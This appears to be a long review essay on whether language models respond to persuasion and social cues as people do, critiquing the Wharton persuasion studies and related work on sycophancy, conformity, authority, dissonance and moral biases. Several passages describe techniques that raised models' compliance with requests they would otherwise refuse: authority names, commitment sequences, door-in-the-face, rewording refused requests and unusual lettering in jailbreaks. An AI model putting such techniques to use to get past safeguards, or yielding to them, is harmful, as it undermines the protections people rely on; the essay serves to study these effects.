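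The social-proof control is the most striking. The user said that he had asked other language models to call him names for a study, that 8 per cent had complied, and that he was fine with it. As social proof, this should discourage compliance, since nearly all the other models had refused. Yet the model complied 90.4 per cent of the time, about 72 points above the bare request. Something else in the prompt must have been responsible, perhaps the mention of a study or the user's consent. Raising the 8 per cent to 92 per cent added only 5 points, so almost none of this very large framing effect came from social proof.

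The unity control has the opposite problem, because its compliance rate of 2.1 per cent is far below that of the bare request. In both versions the user says that few people understand how he thinks and feels, and the persuasive version adds that the model does understand him and feels like family. In one published reply, the model responded to the user as someone who seemed to be having a hard time, which suggests that it is less likely to insult a person who sounds lonely. The added sentences may have worked by creating a bond, as the unity principle requires, or by making the user sound less unhappy. The persuasive version raises compliance by 44 points over the control, but by 28 over the bare request.

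The other insult pairs are closer to what one would want:

- Liking: the control user praises humans and the test user praises the model. Both prompts contain a compliment of similar length, so the 21-point difference comes from who receives it. An extra friendly sentence can't explain it.
- Authority: the control names a man with no knowledge of AI, and the test prompt names a world-famous developer. This compares an expert with a declared non-expert, which could exaggerate the effect, although even the non-expert's assurance did better than the bare request.
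- Reciprocity: the user has done the model a favour in both versions. Only the effort varies, from a little of his time to all of it. The prompts therefore test whether a bigger favour earns more, and neither rate is far from the bare request.
- Scarcity: the user offers either unlimited time or 60 seconds. In both versions the model has already agreed to help with an unnamed task, so the experiment shows what a deadline does after a promise.

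Press summaries tend to omit these distinctions. For example, Dolan writes that the control prompts simply asked for the prohibited action, but only the control prompts for commitment did that.

#### The same problem in the 2026 prompts

Several of the 2026 prompts, including those for authority and unity, tell the model that it is a student and describe a short scene. In the authority scene, a famous scientist and a stranger are both standing nearby, and the scientist asks the question in one version while the stranger asks it in the other. Because both people appear in both versions, the mere presence of a famous name can't explain the 10-point difference.

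However, a model playing the student in this scene has to work out what the student would do. Most students would answer a great scientist, and most people would tell their sister things they would not tell a stranger. A model could predict this correctly without any deference or family feeling of its own. The 2025 prompts addressed the model directly as a language model, so they were a better test of whether the model itself responds to authority. The unity pair also changes more than shared identity, because the student knows a sister and has reason to trust her.

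In the social-proof pair, both prompts present the subject as ordinary coursework, but the persuasive one adds a remark about what students commonly do, which is information about how people normally use the answer. A model that treats cues as evidence would take this into account, so the 19-point gain doesn't require anything like a wish to follow the crowd. A comparison the researchers described to Dolan is more revealing. A survey of people made models more likely to comply, but a survey of AIs had no effect. If models treated such surveys purely as evidence about what an AI may do, the answers of other AIs ought to matter at least as much. The interview gives no numbers for this comparison either.

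In the example prompts, effects tend to be larger when the persuasive version also changes the information in the conversation or the relationship between the people in it. The three principles whose prompts did this added 19 to 36 points. The reciprocity and liking pairs differ almost purely in social terms, and each added 7 points. In the reciprocity pair, the user supplies the same notes in both versions but claims in one to have taken more trouble over them. In the liking pair, praise replaces a neutral reason for getting in touch. Authority and scarcity, which also leave the request itself unchanged, added 10 and 9. This grouping was made after the fact from one published pair per principle, and it fails for the 2025 insult, where a deadline alone added 72 points. But if it holds for newer models, a good part of the 16-point average comes from things that a careful reader might reasonably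 take into account.

#### Commitment and the missing control

Commitment produced the largest average effect in both studies, and its control is the least well matched. In the insult version, the user first asks the model to call him a bozo, the model does so, and he then asks for "jerk". The control has no earlier exchange, so the two conditions differ in whether there was a previous turn at all, whether it was on a similar subject, and whether the model had just done the same kind of thing. A person might comply the second time to be consistent, while a language model may simply continue the pattern in the conversation.

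*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tests a different technique, in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Each of its 60 test items asks for a harmless but touchy opinion, such as which institution of a certain type deserves a particular criticism. In one condition Jordan asked for the opinion directly, and in another the model first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic.

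This harmless warm-up lowered compliance on all nine models, by 18 points on average. In the three models that were also in the 2026 Wharton study, compliance fell from 29.8 to 0.3 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5), from 46.0 to 11.5 (GPT-5 mini) and from 14.2 to 3.7 (Gemini 3 Flash). An earlier friendly exchange doesn't seem to make models more compliant in general. If the same is true of the Wharton requests, the commitment effect depends on the earlier answer being the same kind as the one the user wants next. A wish for consistency and the continuation of a pattern fit that result equally well.

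The main result is another reason for caution about general claims, because asking for too much first had opposite effects on different models. It raised compliance on Anthropic's Opus 5 from 29.3 to 65.8 per cent, and three other Anthropic models also complied more often. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it lowered compliance from 24.7 to 1.7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 also became less compliant, by about 16 points each, and two smaller models barely changed. In a further condition, the refused first request was on an unrelated topic. Every model complied less often in this condition than when the first request was related, so retreating from a larger request to a smaller one had some positive effect on all of them. That effect outweighed the model's own recent refusal on only some models. A researcher who tested only Opus 5 might therefore have concluded that models share the human tendency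 to meet a concession with a concession, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the reverse.

#### Many conversations, few sentences

These studies are less conclusive than their large numbers of conversations make them look. With 1,000 conversations per prompt, chance would rarely shift the difference between two rates by more than 4 or 5 percentage points, so the results are very precise for the particular sentences tested. But the 28,000 conversations from 2025 contain only two versions of each principle, one per request, and repeating a sentence about Andrew Ng a thousand times can't show what other appeals to authority would do.

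Jordan found that most of the variation in the effect came from real differences between items, so precision improves with more items but hardly at all with more repetitions. Jordan also notes that the 2026 Wharton study was preregistered. Committing to a plan in advance guards against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but it doesn't make one sentence representative of a persuasion principle. The ideal experiment would have hundreds of differently worded appeals to authority, each with its own control, and perhaps 20 conversations for each.

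In another study, *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency-care patients used one of five tactics to press models for what they wanted, and no tactic was significantly more successful than any other. The models gave way in 35.1 per cent of cases under the least successful tactic and 39.3 per cent under the most successful, which was citing medical authority. *SycoEval-EM* infers that resistance to pressure is a general property of a model. That would count against the strict learned-pattern explanation, in which models learn a separate link for each cue. But the rates could also be similar because the choice of tactic added little and the models were responding to the patients' insistence or to the request itself.

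The content of a request can matter far more than its social framing. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused, each asking for something usable such as instructions or a text to send, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused in 263 cases. Of the persuasion principles in the two Wharton studies, only commitment with GPT-4o mini came close to that when averaged over requests.

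### Tips and threats

If models had motives like ours, they might work harder for a reward or to avoid a punishment. Many users believe they do. In late 2023 a social media post suggested that promising a tip improved a model's answers, and *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested the idea with promised tips from $1 to $1,000. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

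Shortly after the first persuasion study, part of the Wharton group tested both beliefs in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). They gave five models 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each. They compared a plain prompt with eight versions that each added something to it. Some additions were offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars for the right answer. Others were threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and one was a forwarded email saying that a model that failed would be shut down and replaced.

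The additions made very little difference overall. On the science questions, 5 of 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant. On the engineering questions, 10 were, nearly all of them for two Gemini models. The email sharply lowered scores on the engineering questions because the Gemini models replied to it instead of answering. The only notable improvement was almost 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash when the prompt included an elaborate story about a mother's cancer treatment.

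Scores on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35, and the report presents these changes as a real but unpredictable effect of wording. Some of the variation must be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts with the same prompt will typically differ by about 14 points, and a few differences of 36 points would be unsurprising among thousands of such comparisons.

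This study tested the same version of GPT-4o mini as the first persuasion experiment. In that experiment, mentioning a deadline or a famous name could change how often the model agreed to call someone a jerk by 40 points or more. Here, none of the eight additions to the prompt had a significant effect on its exam scores, probably because the two studies measured different things. GPT-4o mini can produce an insult as easily as a polite refusal, so a small change in the prompt may determine which one it gives. But nothing the user offers will enable it to solve a physics problem beyond its ability. Much the same is true of a person taking an exam, so the result is weak evidence against human-like motives.

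It does count against the practical advice that often accompanies the persuasion findings. Meincke and colleagues suggest that users might get better work from a model by treating it as a thoughtful manager treats a colleague, with clear goals, candid feedback and encouragement. Encouragement differs from a bribe or a threat, and none of these studies tested it. But after its tests with exam questions, the same group advised keeping instructions simple and clear, because extra material can confuse a model or distract it from the question.

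## Do models respond to social cues as people do?

Models often respond to the same social cues as people, usually in the same direction, but the size of the effect and how it grows or fades can be very different. Few researchers have run the same experiment on both. Most comparisons set new model results beside human experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, which used different tasks and did not all measure the same thing.

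### What the experiments on people found

The commitment principle has the longest record. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens, and 17 per cent agreed. Among those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign on the same subject, 76 per cent did. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Most later experiments found a much smaller effect. In a 1983 meta-analysis covering fifteen years of experiments, Arthur Beaman and colleagues called the effect weak and noted that nearly half the studies had found no effect or the reverse. The average effect in such reviews is a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which is a gain of 10 to 20 percentage points if about half of people would comply anyway.

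The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published the classic experiment on responses to authority in 1966. A man the nurses had never met phoned hospital wards, said he was a doctor, and told the nurse on duty to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the drug's label. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug (a harmless substitute) before an observer stopped them. In a 1977 experiment, where nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 complied. Hofling's experiment also had no comparison group in which the caller didn't claim to be a doctor, so it doesn't show how much that claim increased compliance.

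Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the usual human baseline for social proof. A volunteer had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several confederates had named the same wrong line. People who answered alone almost never made a mistake, but volunteers in the group went along with the wrong answer about 37 per cent of the time. One confederate had little influence, two had more, and three had nearly the full effect. If one other person gave the right answer, most of the effect disappeared. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 experiments of this type and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

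### Are the effects on models larger?

Meincke and colleagues remarked that the effects in their 2025 experiment were an order of magnitude larger than is typical in social science. The foot-in-the-door reviews allow a rough check. For two groups of equal size with compliance rates p₁ and p₂, and an average rate p̄, the correlation between receiving the cue and complying is

r = (p₂ − p₁) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))

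The overall 2025 rates of 33.3 and 72.0 per cent give r = 0.39, two to four times the human figure for the foot-in-the-door technique. The remark holds better for r², the share of variation that the cue explains, which is 0.15 for the model and 0.01 to 0.04 for people. The same formula gives r = 0.16 for the 2026 experiment on newer models, well inside the human range. Commitment remained the exception at r = 0.38, and its control prompt was the least well matched of the seven.

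Repeated runs of one prompt, and the borderline requests of the 2026 study, make even these figures overstate the effect a cue would have in a varied population facing varied requests. When psychologists test 1,000 people, some would never have complied and others would have complied anyway, so the cue can't change what either group does. Running one prompt 1,000 times on one model is more like asking the same hesitant person 1,000 times and wiping his memory after each. The near match between Hofling's nurses (95 per cent) and GPT-4o mini's compliance when a famous name accompanied the drug request (also 95 per cent) is a coincidence, because different wording would have changed either number a lot, as the 1977 experiment did for nurses.

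The absolute size of an effect depends heavily on the set-up, so it may be more useful to check whether a model's compliance rises and falls in the same circumstances as a person's.

### Distance, source and allies

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked whether models' moral opinions respond to social cues as people's do. Most researchers measure sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the cost of accuracy, as a single rate of giving in, but Wang and Koch wanted to know when models give in. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, and had them answer on a scale from 1 to 7. For seven of the models, they recorded the probability of each number, so they could detect a loss of confidence even when the answer stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't expose its probabilities, so they sampled 20 answers instead.

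Their first study was based on a 1961 theory that people accept views near their own and reject those beyond a certain distance. The researchers reminded each model of its earlier answer, then showed it an argument for a position on the other side of the scale, between one and six points away. When the distance was one or two points, the models' average answer moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way to the new position. At four points or more, it moved only 7 to 24 per cent. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was instead more likely to adopt distant positions. A separate judge model detected no difference in argument quality that could explain the result.

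The models' responses resemble people's, but only loosely. A reader who treats arguments as evidence might also discount a stranger whose view is far from his own, so the curve is consistent with sensible reasoning as well as stubbornness. Wang and Koch also had no human comparison group. One of their sets of dilemmas came with more than 17,000 human answers, but people gave these without pressure, so they can't show how far people would have moved under pressure. The pattern did not appear on 17 factual questions, and Qwen-3.7-Max never shifted towards the wrong answer.

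#### A false memory

In the second study, the researchers told each model that a position it had not favoured was its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o adopted the position 91 per cent of the time when it was supposedly its own, 44 per cent when it was the user's and 17 per cent when it came from another AI. Most of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the position in 81 per cent of trials when a note called it "your previous answer", and in 13 per cent when the same note left out "your". Newer models accepted their supposed earlier answers far less often, GPT-5.4 in 12 per cent of trials and Sonnet 4.5 in 19 per cent.

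Wang and Koch compare this with people's habit of defending positions they have committed to. But a person who is told he said something yesterday can usually check the claim against his memory. A model in a new conversation has no such memory, so the sentence in its prompt is its only evidence of what it said before. A model that accepts that sentence may be naive rather than loyal to a past commitment.

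The follow-up test has a related problem. After a model had accepted the false answer, the researchers argued for its original view, and most models still chose the false answer in 26 to 47 per cent of cases. The paper attributes this to the model's commitment in the previous round. However, the second round was a separate call, so the model carried nothing over from the first, and the prompt stated the planted position again. The persistence may show only that the cue still worked alongside a counterargument, on dilemmas that the researchers had selected because the cue had worked on them before.

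#### One against three

The third study resembles Asch's. A model gave its opinion, read arguments from three other copies of itself that the researchers had assigned to particular positions, and then answered again. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more peers disagreed. The five more capable models kept their first answers when two of the three peers disagreed. Three of those five weakened only when all three peers disagreed. Asch similarly found that people conformed less when they had a single ally in the group.

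In detail, the models behaved less like people. GPT-4o's probability for its first answer rose by an average of 0.13 when all three peers agreed with it, and by 0.27 when one agreed and two disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more confident even when all three peers disagreed with them. An ally helped Asch's volunteers to say what they could see, but nothing in his results suggests that disagreement from a majority strengthens a person's view more than unanimous agreement does. One possible reason for the models' behavior is that considering the same dilemma again makes them more confident in their first answer, whatever the peers say. The researchers could test this by asking again without peers.

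The comparison with Asch is also loose because the peers gave reasons, whereas his confederates only named a line. There was no correct answer, so a model that changed its answer after reading three arguments may have been responding to their content.

### Experts and crowds

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested social cues without supporting arguments. The study gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, two factual and one moral. Each prompt ended with a sentence saying that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. A coin toss decided whether that answer was right, so across the experiment the stated answers carried no information about the right ones.

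The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer after being told that nine others had given it. The last column gives the range across the four models, calculated from their accuracy when told nothing about others' answers.

| Questions | Nine experts (%) | Nine language models (%) | Wrong with no one else's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 | 10–12 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 | 4–11 |
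| Moral judgement | 63.9 | 38.7 | 13–38 |

Nine friends influenced the models about as much as nine language models did. On the reading questions, both had very little effect beyond the 10 to 12 per cent of answers the models would have got wrong by themselves. Asch's majority, who were ordinary people with no special knowledge of lines, swayed their companion in more than a third of cases. A crowd of peers therefore influenced these models much less than it influenced Asch's volunteers, although the word "experts" had a large effect.

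In the statistical model that Bajaj and Tiganj fitted, describing the group as experts instead of language models multiplied the odds of conforming by about 2.7. Increasing the group from one respondent to nine multiplied the odds by only about 1.4, if the group-size term uses natural logarithms. Both figures are rough averages because the two factors interact.

For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also measure how far the cue moved the probabilities behind the answer. On reading questions where the crowd was wrong, nine experts shifted the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 7.97 towards the wrong answer, and nine friends shifted them by 2.31. If the model had initially given the right answer a probability of 99.99 per cent (a log-odds of 9.21), the friends would have lowered it to 99.9 per cent and the experts to about 78 per cent. The friends had an effect, but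 it would rarely show in the model's answers.

In a second experiment, the four models were shown a disagreement between a human and another language model. They seldom changed their original answers, but when they did, they sided with a human expert 81 to 95 per cent of the time. If the human was a friend, they sided more often with the other language model. A general wish to please people would not produce that pattern.

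#### Does the absence of a social cost matter?

Psychologists distinguish between going along with others because their answers seem informative and doing so to avoid disapproval. Bajaj and Tiganj argue that a model in their experiment had no disapproval to fear, so the effect is best read as a learned heuristic, either treating experts as strong evidence or following text that calls for deference.

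This is evidence against fear of disapproval as a motive, but it doesn't settle whether learned patterns or human-like psychology explains the response. People also learn to trust experts, and they do so even when no one is watching. A model might have acquired from human text some internal counterpart of the fear of disapproval, which could operate even where nobody can disapprove, much as some people lower their voices in an empty church. The weak influence of friends and crowds here is evidence against that possibility, because they are a major source of such pressure for people.

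The models also had some reason to trust the experts. A coin flip decided the experts' answers, but each prompt presented them as real, and nine real experts who agree are usually right. On reading comprehension, a careful reader would still check the experts' answer against the passage in the prompt. A model that gave their wrong answer in more than a third of such cases trusted them too much, though perhaps for a sound reason.

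### The same cue can push models in opposite directions

A claim of authority can have opposite effects on different models, as asking for too much first did in Jordan's tests. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, argued against six models' correct answers for up to four rounds. In some conversations, they added a note that presented the speaker as having supervisory authority or as a member of the model's own group. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B kept its answer 45 per cent of the time without the authority note and 32 per cent with it. The note raised Mistral 7B's rate from 9 to 27 per cent and left GPT-4o mini's almost unchanged at around 83.

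Human experiments disagree as well, and Huang and colleagues cite work in which people found a peer more persuasive than a supervisor. Their own results varied much more between models than between tactics. Without any added cue, GPT-4o mini kept its correct answer in 72 per cent of cases on average across three subjects, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did so in under 4 per cent. Larger models did not always resist better, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 outperformed the version ten times as large.

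A claim about how "models" respond to authority averages over systems that may have little in common. People vary too, but psychologists who report an effect have usually tested a sample of people. Four or eight models chosen for convenience are a poor substitute for such a sample, and within a year a model's successor may respond differently.

### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Researchers have claimed that models resemble people more closely in cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. He is more likely to question the evidence, or to think of a grandmother who chain-smoked until she was 90, than to stop. In experiments, psychologists have volunteers write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Volunteers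 who believe they chose to write it tend to move towards its view afterwards, while those who were ordered to usually don't, because the order explains their behaviour.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated topic in statistics. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin according to its broad knowledge of him. The main study had 900 conversations. In half the prompts, the researchers ordered a particular essay. In the other half, they told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful, as is usual in experiments on people.

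Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing an essay praising him and lower after writing one criticising him. On a standardised scale, the gap between the two ratings was 1.76 when the researchers had ordered the essay and 2.32 when the model had supposedly chosen it. They had predicted that offering a choice would make no difference to a machine. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but leave open how closely its behaviour reflects the way people change their minds.

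The choice effect has the same direction in GPT-4o as in people, but different proportions. About three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model was given no choice, a condition in which the theory predicts little change in people. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a second cause, that a positive essay makes positive text more likely to follow. The human result is also standard material in introductory psychology courses, as the Harvard Gazette notes, so GPT-4o's training data must have included many descriptions of it. The gaming problem therefore applies to the choice effect, although a model that only imitated textbook descriptions should have shown hardly any shift when ordered to write the essay.

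Lehr and colleagues also emphasize the size of the effects, which they say no experiment on people has matched. Their measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread within each group. It was 3.2 when GPT-4o was given an order and 4.2 when it was given a choice. People's ratings vary partly because they hold different opinions of Putin, whereas ratings from 150 conversations with the same model vary only by chance. That smaller spread produces a larger d for the same difference in ratings, so the figures are weak evidence of whether GPT-4o moved further along the rating scale than a person would have.

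#### The critics and the reply

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) made two objections, one of them about explanation. Lehr's team had treated the influence of earlier text as a rival to their own account, but everything a model does depends on the text in its context window, the stretch of conversation it can take into account. If GPT-4o had a self-like state, that state would also work through this text. The objection is correct, but it also limits the critics' own case, because showing that an effect came from the context window doesn't rule out a psychological description, just as tracing a person's decision to their neurons doesn't.

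The other objection rests on new data from Cummins and colleagues, who repeated the first and simpler of the original studies three times. In some conversations, they supplied the essay themselves instead of having the model write it, and GPT-4o's ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. Dissonance theory attributes attitude change to the person's own act, so a shift that occurs no matter who wrote the essay is poor evidence for dissonance.

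The letter did not, however, test the effect of choice, which was the original paper's main argument. The letter pointed out that arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, and that nobody had shown the effect of choice to be different. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also offered further data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

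The two sides agree that GPT-4o's ratings shift, and both could accept that it feels nothing. They disagree about whether offering the model a free choice affects its ratings through anything like a self. An experiment could independently vary who writes the essay and who is said to have chosen freely, the model or the user. If the model's ratings moved further only when it had written the essay and was said to have chosen freely, that would support the self-like explanation. If they moved just as far when the user was said to have chosen, the phrase about choosing freely would probably explain the extra shift by itself. The experiment would need to word the offer in several ways.

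### Where people and models part

Studies that compare models with people often find the same tendency in both, but a stronger one in models. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked early models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Like people, the models preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to be more uncompromising.

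Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. According to an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Both showed the bias, but it was stronger in the models. The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

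Cheung and colleagues then found a bias that people did not share. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral questions, even when rewording reversed what "no" meant. For example, if someone finds a mistake in a colleague's accounts, a model with this bias may answer "no" both when she asks whether she should report it and when she asks whether she should keep quiet about it, which gives her opposite advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) reports that the pattern persisted in more natural dilemmas, again only in models.

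Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models agree with people on such questions no longer held. This is another reason not to judge a social cue's effect from a single pair of prompts.

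Models can also be less sensitive than people to changes in meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. To give an invented example, "She hid the letter to spare him" and "She hid the letter to scare him" differ by one character but describe very different acts. People's ratings changed with the meaning much more than the models' did, even when the model was Centaur, which was trained on data from psychological experiments.

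Models sometimes react to a change that means nothing to a person and overlook one that means a lot. If they were simply noisier than people, they would overreact to everything. Together, the two kinds of mismatch suggest that models respond more to similarities between texts than to similarities between the situations they describe. That favours the strict form of the learned-pattern explanation, at least for the models and scenarios in these studies. It doesn't show that the same is true of flattery or authority, which none of the three teams tested.

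#### Can a model stand in for a person?

Companies sometimes test how persuasive a model is by having it try to persuade another model. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to talk another into handing over money. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) replaced the target model with people. Their persuader, built on ChatGPT-4o, asked for money over six to ten turns without giving any good cause, and 32.4 per cent of people in the control group agreed to pay. Fan's team compares this with the success rate of up to 57 per cent that OpenAI had reported between models, and warns that such tests may overstate how easily AI can persuade people.

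The comparison supports the warning but does not reliably measure the gap. The 57 per cent is a maximum, and the persuaders may not have used the same instructions. The control group's 133 members were split across three scenarios, so the human figure probably comes from about 45 people, and chance could move it by about 14 points either way. The participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts. If that made them more generous, real victims would be harder to persuade, and the gap would be wider.

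Fan and colleagues suggest that people notice the intention to persuade and judge whether the speaker is credible. One participant refused because the agent's replies were vague and unconvincing. Some newer models also detect flattery, so the difference between people and models is probably one of degree. Still, a persuasion rate measured on one can't be applied to the other, even when both are responding to the same persuader.

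### Failures that no person would share

Some model failures have no human counterpart. For example, models have answered requests they would normally refuse when only the visual form of the text changed. A clerk who refuses to reveal a password when asked aloud won't reveal it because the request is written in unusual lettering. Such failures may suggest that models and people comply for unrelated reasons, but they don't establish it.

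*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) explains why such errors look strange. People make mistakes near the limits of what they know, and someone who makes one mistake in calculus tends to make others. They do worse when tired, and they often know when a subject is beyond them. The models of the time made mistakes that seemed randomly spread across easy and hard subjects, and they were no less confident when they were wrong. Schneier and Sanders write that a model that could explain what makes a product profitable might forget what money is.

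But Schneier and Sanders also list odd model behaviors that are more human than they appear. The wording of a question can change both opinion poll results and a chatbot's answers. Both people and models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some successful jailbreaks resemble tricks that people play on each other, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that a request is a joke, while others would fool no human. So the same system can fail in both human-like and unfamiliar ways.

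The strange failures refute the claim that a model always refuses and complies for the same reasons as a person. If a model refused because it understood the request as a clerk would, changing the lettering would make no difference as long as the request stayed readable. The failures do not refute the narrower claim that one state inside the model works like deference. To refuse, a model must first treat the request as one it should refuse. Unusual lettering may prevent that step, so that deference never comes into play. An expert's name may work later, after the model has registered the request as doubtful. If so, the success of unusual lettering does not show whether the expert's name works through something like deference.

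*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared GPT models with people on tests of understanding what others think and know. It suggests that the models may have been able to draw the necessary inferences but, unlike people, did not draw them spontaneously to resolve uncertainty. A model might likewise have a general response to authority that only some prompts trigger. According to the study, models' successes, as well as their failures, can also come from processes unlike those in people. A model that defers to a professor exactly as a student would could therefore be doing so through a process unlike the student's.

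Before anyone knew that lettering and labels could change a model's behaviour, a strong response to an expert's name was hard to explain unless the model had some grasp of expertise. Models are now known to respond to many features of text that have no social meaning, and the expert's name may work in the same way. Claims of human-like influence therefore need stronger evidence. A researcher could convey the expert's standing in ways that share few words or formatting habits, such as a title, a description of her work, or a colleague's passing remark, and show the same versions to people. If the model complied more with the versions that made her seem more expert to people, the surface of the text would no longer be enough to explain its compliance.

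## Where in training does the responsiveness come from?

Pretraining seems to supply much of the tendency to respond to social cues, and preference training can strengthen or weaken it. The evidence is indirect because the most informative experiments measured sycophancy or cognitive biases rather than whether a model granted a request it would otherwise refuse.

### The training-text hypothesis

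In their 2025 paper, Meincke and colleagues describe what the training text might contain for each of Cialdini's principles. They suggest that titles and credentials come before words such as "should" and "must", that praise comes before cooperation, and that people often agree to a request that follows a favour. A model that had learned these sequences would give compliant words a higher probability when a prompt contained the same cues:

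P(compliance | request, cue) > P(compliance | request, no cue)

Suppose that people in the training text agree to 60 per cent of requests that mention a credential and 30 per cent of those that don't (both figures are invented). A model that learned only these rates would be twice as likely to comply when a request mentions a credential.

The totals can mislead, however, because experts may ask for different things. The table splits the same passages by type of request:

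| | Credential mentioned | No credential |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable requests | 585 of 900 agreed (65%) | 1,755 of 2,700 agreed (65%) |
| Improper requests | 15 of 100 agreed (15%) | 945 of 6,300 agreed (15%) |
| All requests | 600 of 1,000 agreed (60%) | 2,700 of 9,000 agreed (30%) |

In this example, the credential doesn't affect how often people agree to either type of request. It only looks effective because people with credentials mostly ask for acceptable things. A model that recognised a request as improper would predict a 15 per cent chance of agreement, whoever was asking. A model that was unsure whether the request was acceptable would treat the credential as evidence that it was, and would become more compliant. The 2026 Wharton experiment used borderline requests, where a model is most likely to be unsure.

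Some of the proposed sequences also don't include compliance. For unity, Meincke and colleagues expect phrases such as "As fellow Americans, we" to come before requests, but that pattern doesn't include people's answers. For scarcity, they mention "act now", which is the advertiser's wording rather than the customer's reply. They hedge the hypothesis with "might" and "we suspect" and give no counts.

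The developers of the language model OLMo have published its training text, so researchers could estimate how often people in the text agree to improper requests with and without each social-engineering cue. They could then check whether the cues with the largest differences also have the largest effects on the model. A match would support the hypothesis but wouldn't prove it, since cues that are common in the text may also differ in other ways.

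A stronger test would use a cue that the model could not have seen before. Researchers could invent a profession, such as the tarn-warden, and continue pretraining one copy of a model on stories in which people do whatever tarn-wardens ask, and a second copy on stories in which people ignore them. After giving both copies the same later training, the researchers would ask each for an insult and mention that a tarn-warden had approved it. If the first copy complied more often, it must have learned to do so from the stories. If it also accepted tarn-wardens' factual claims more often, even though the stories never covered such claims, it would have learned something broader than a link between a word and compliance.

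### Swapping the finetuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment to find out where language models' cognitive biases come from. It separated the effects of pretraining from those of finetuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller collection of examples. One of the biases they measured was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. They asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. The difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1, was the model's score for that bias. They measured 32 biases in this way, including some social ones such as favouring one's own group.

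The experiment used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each model was originally paired with one of the sets. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on each set three times, with different random settings each time. Biases should be similar across models that share instruction data if that data causes them, and across models that share a pretrained base if pretraining does.

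The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with different bases were on average 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, while models with different instruction data were only 4 per cent further apart than those with the same data. (Both percentages are calculated from the average distances in the paper.) The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned.

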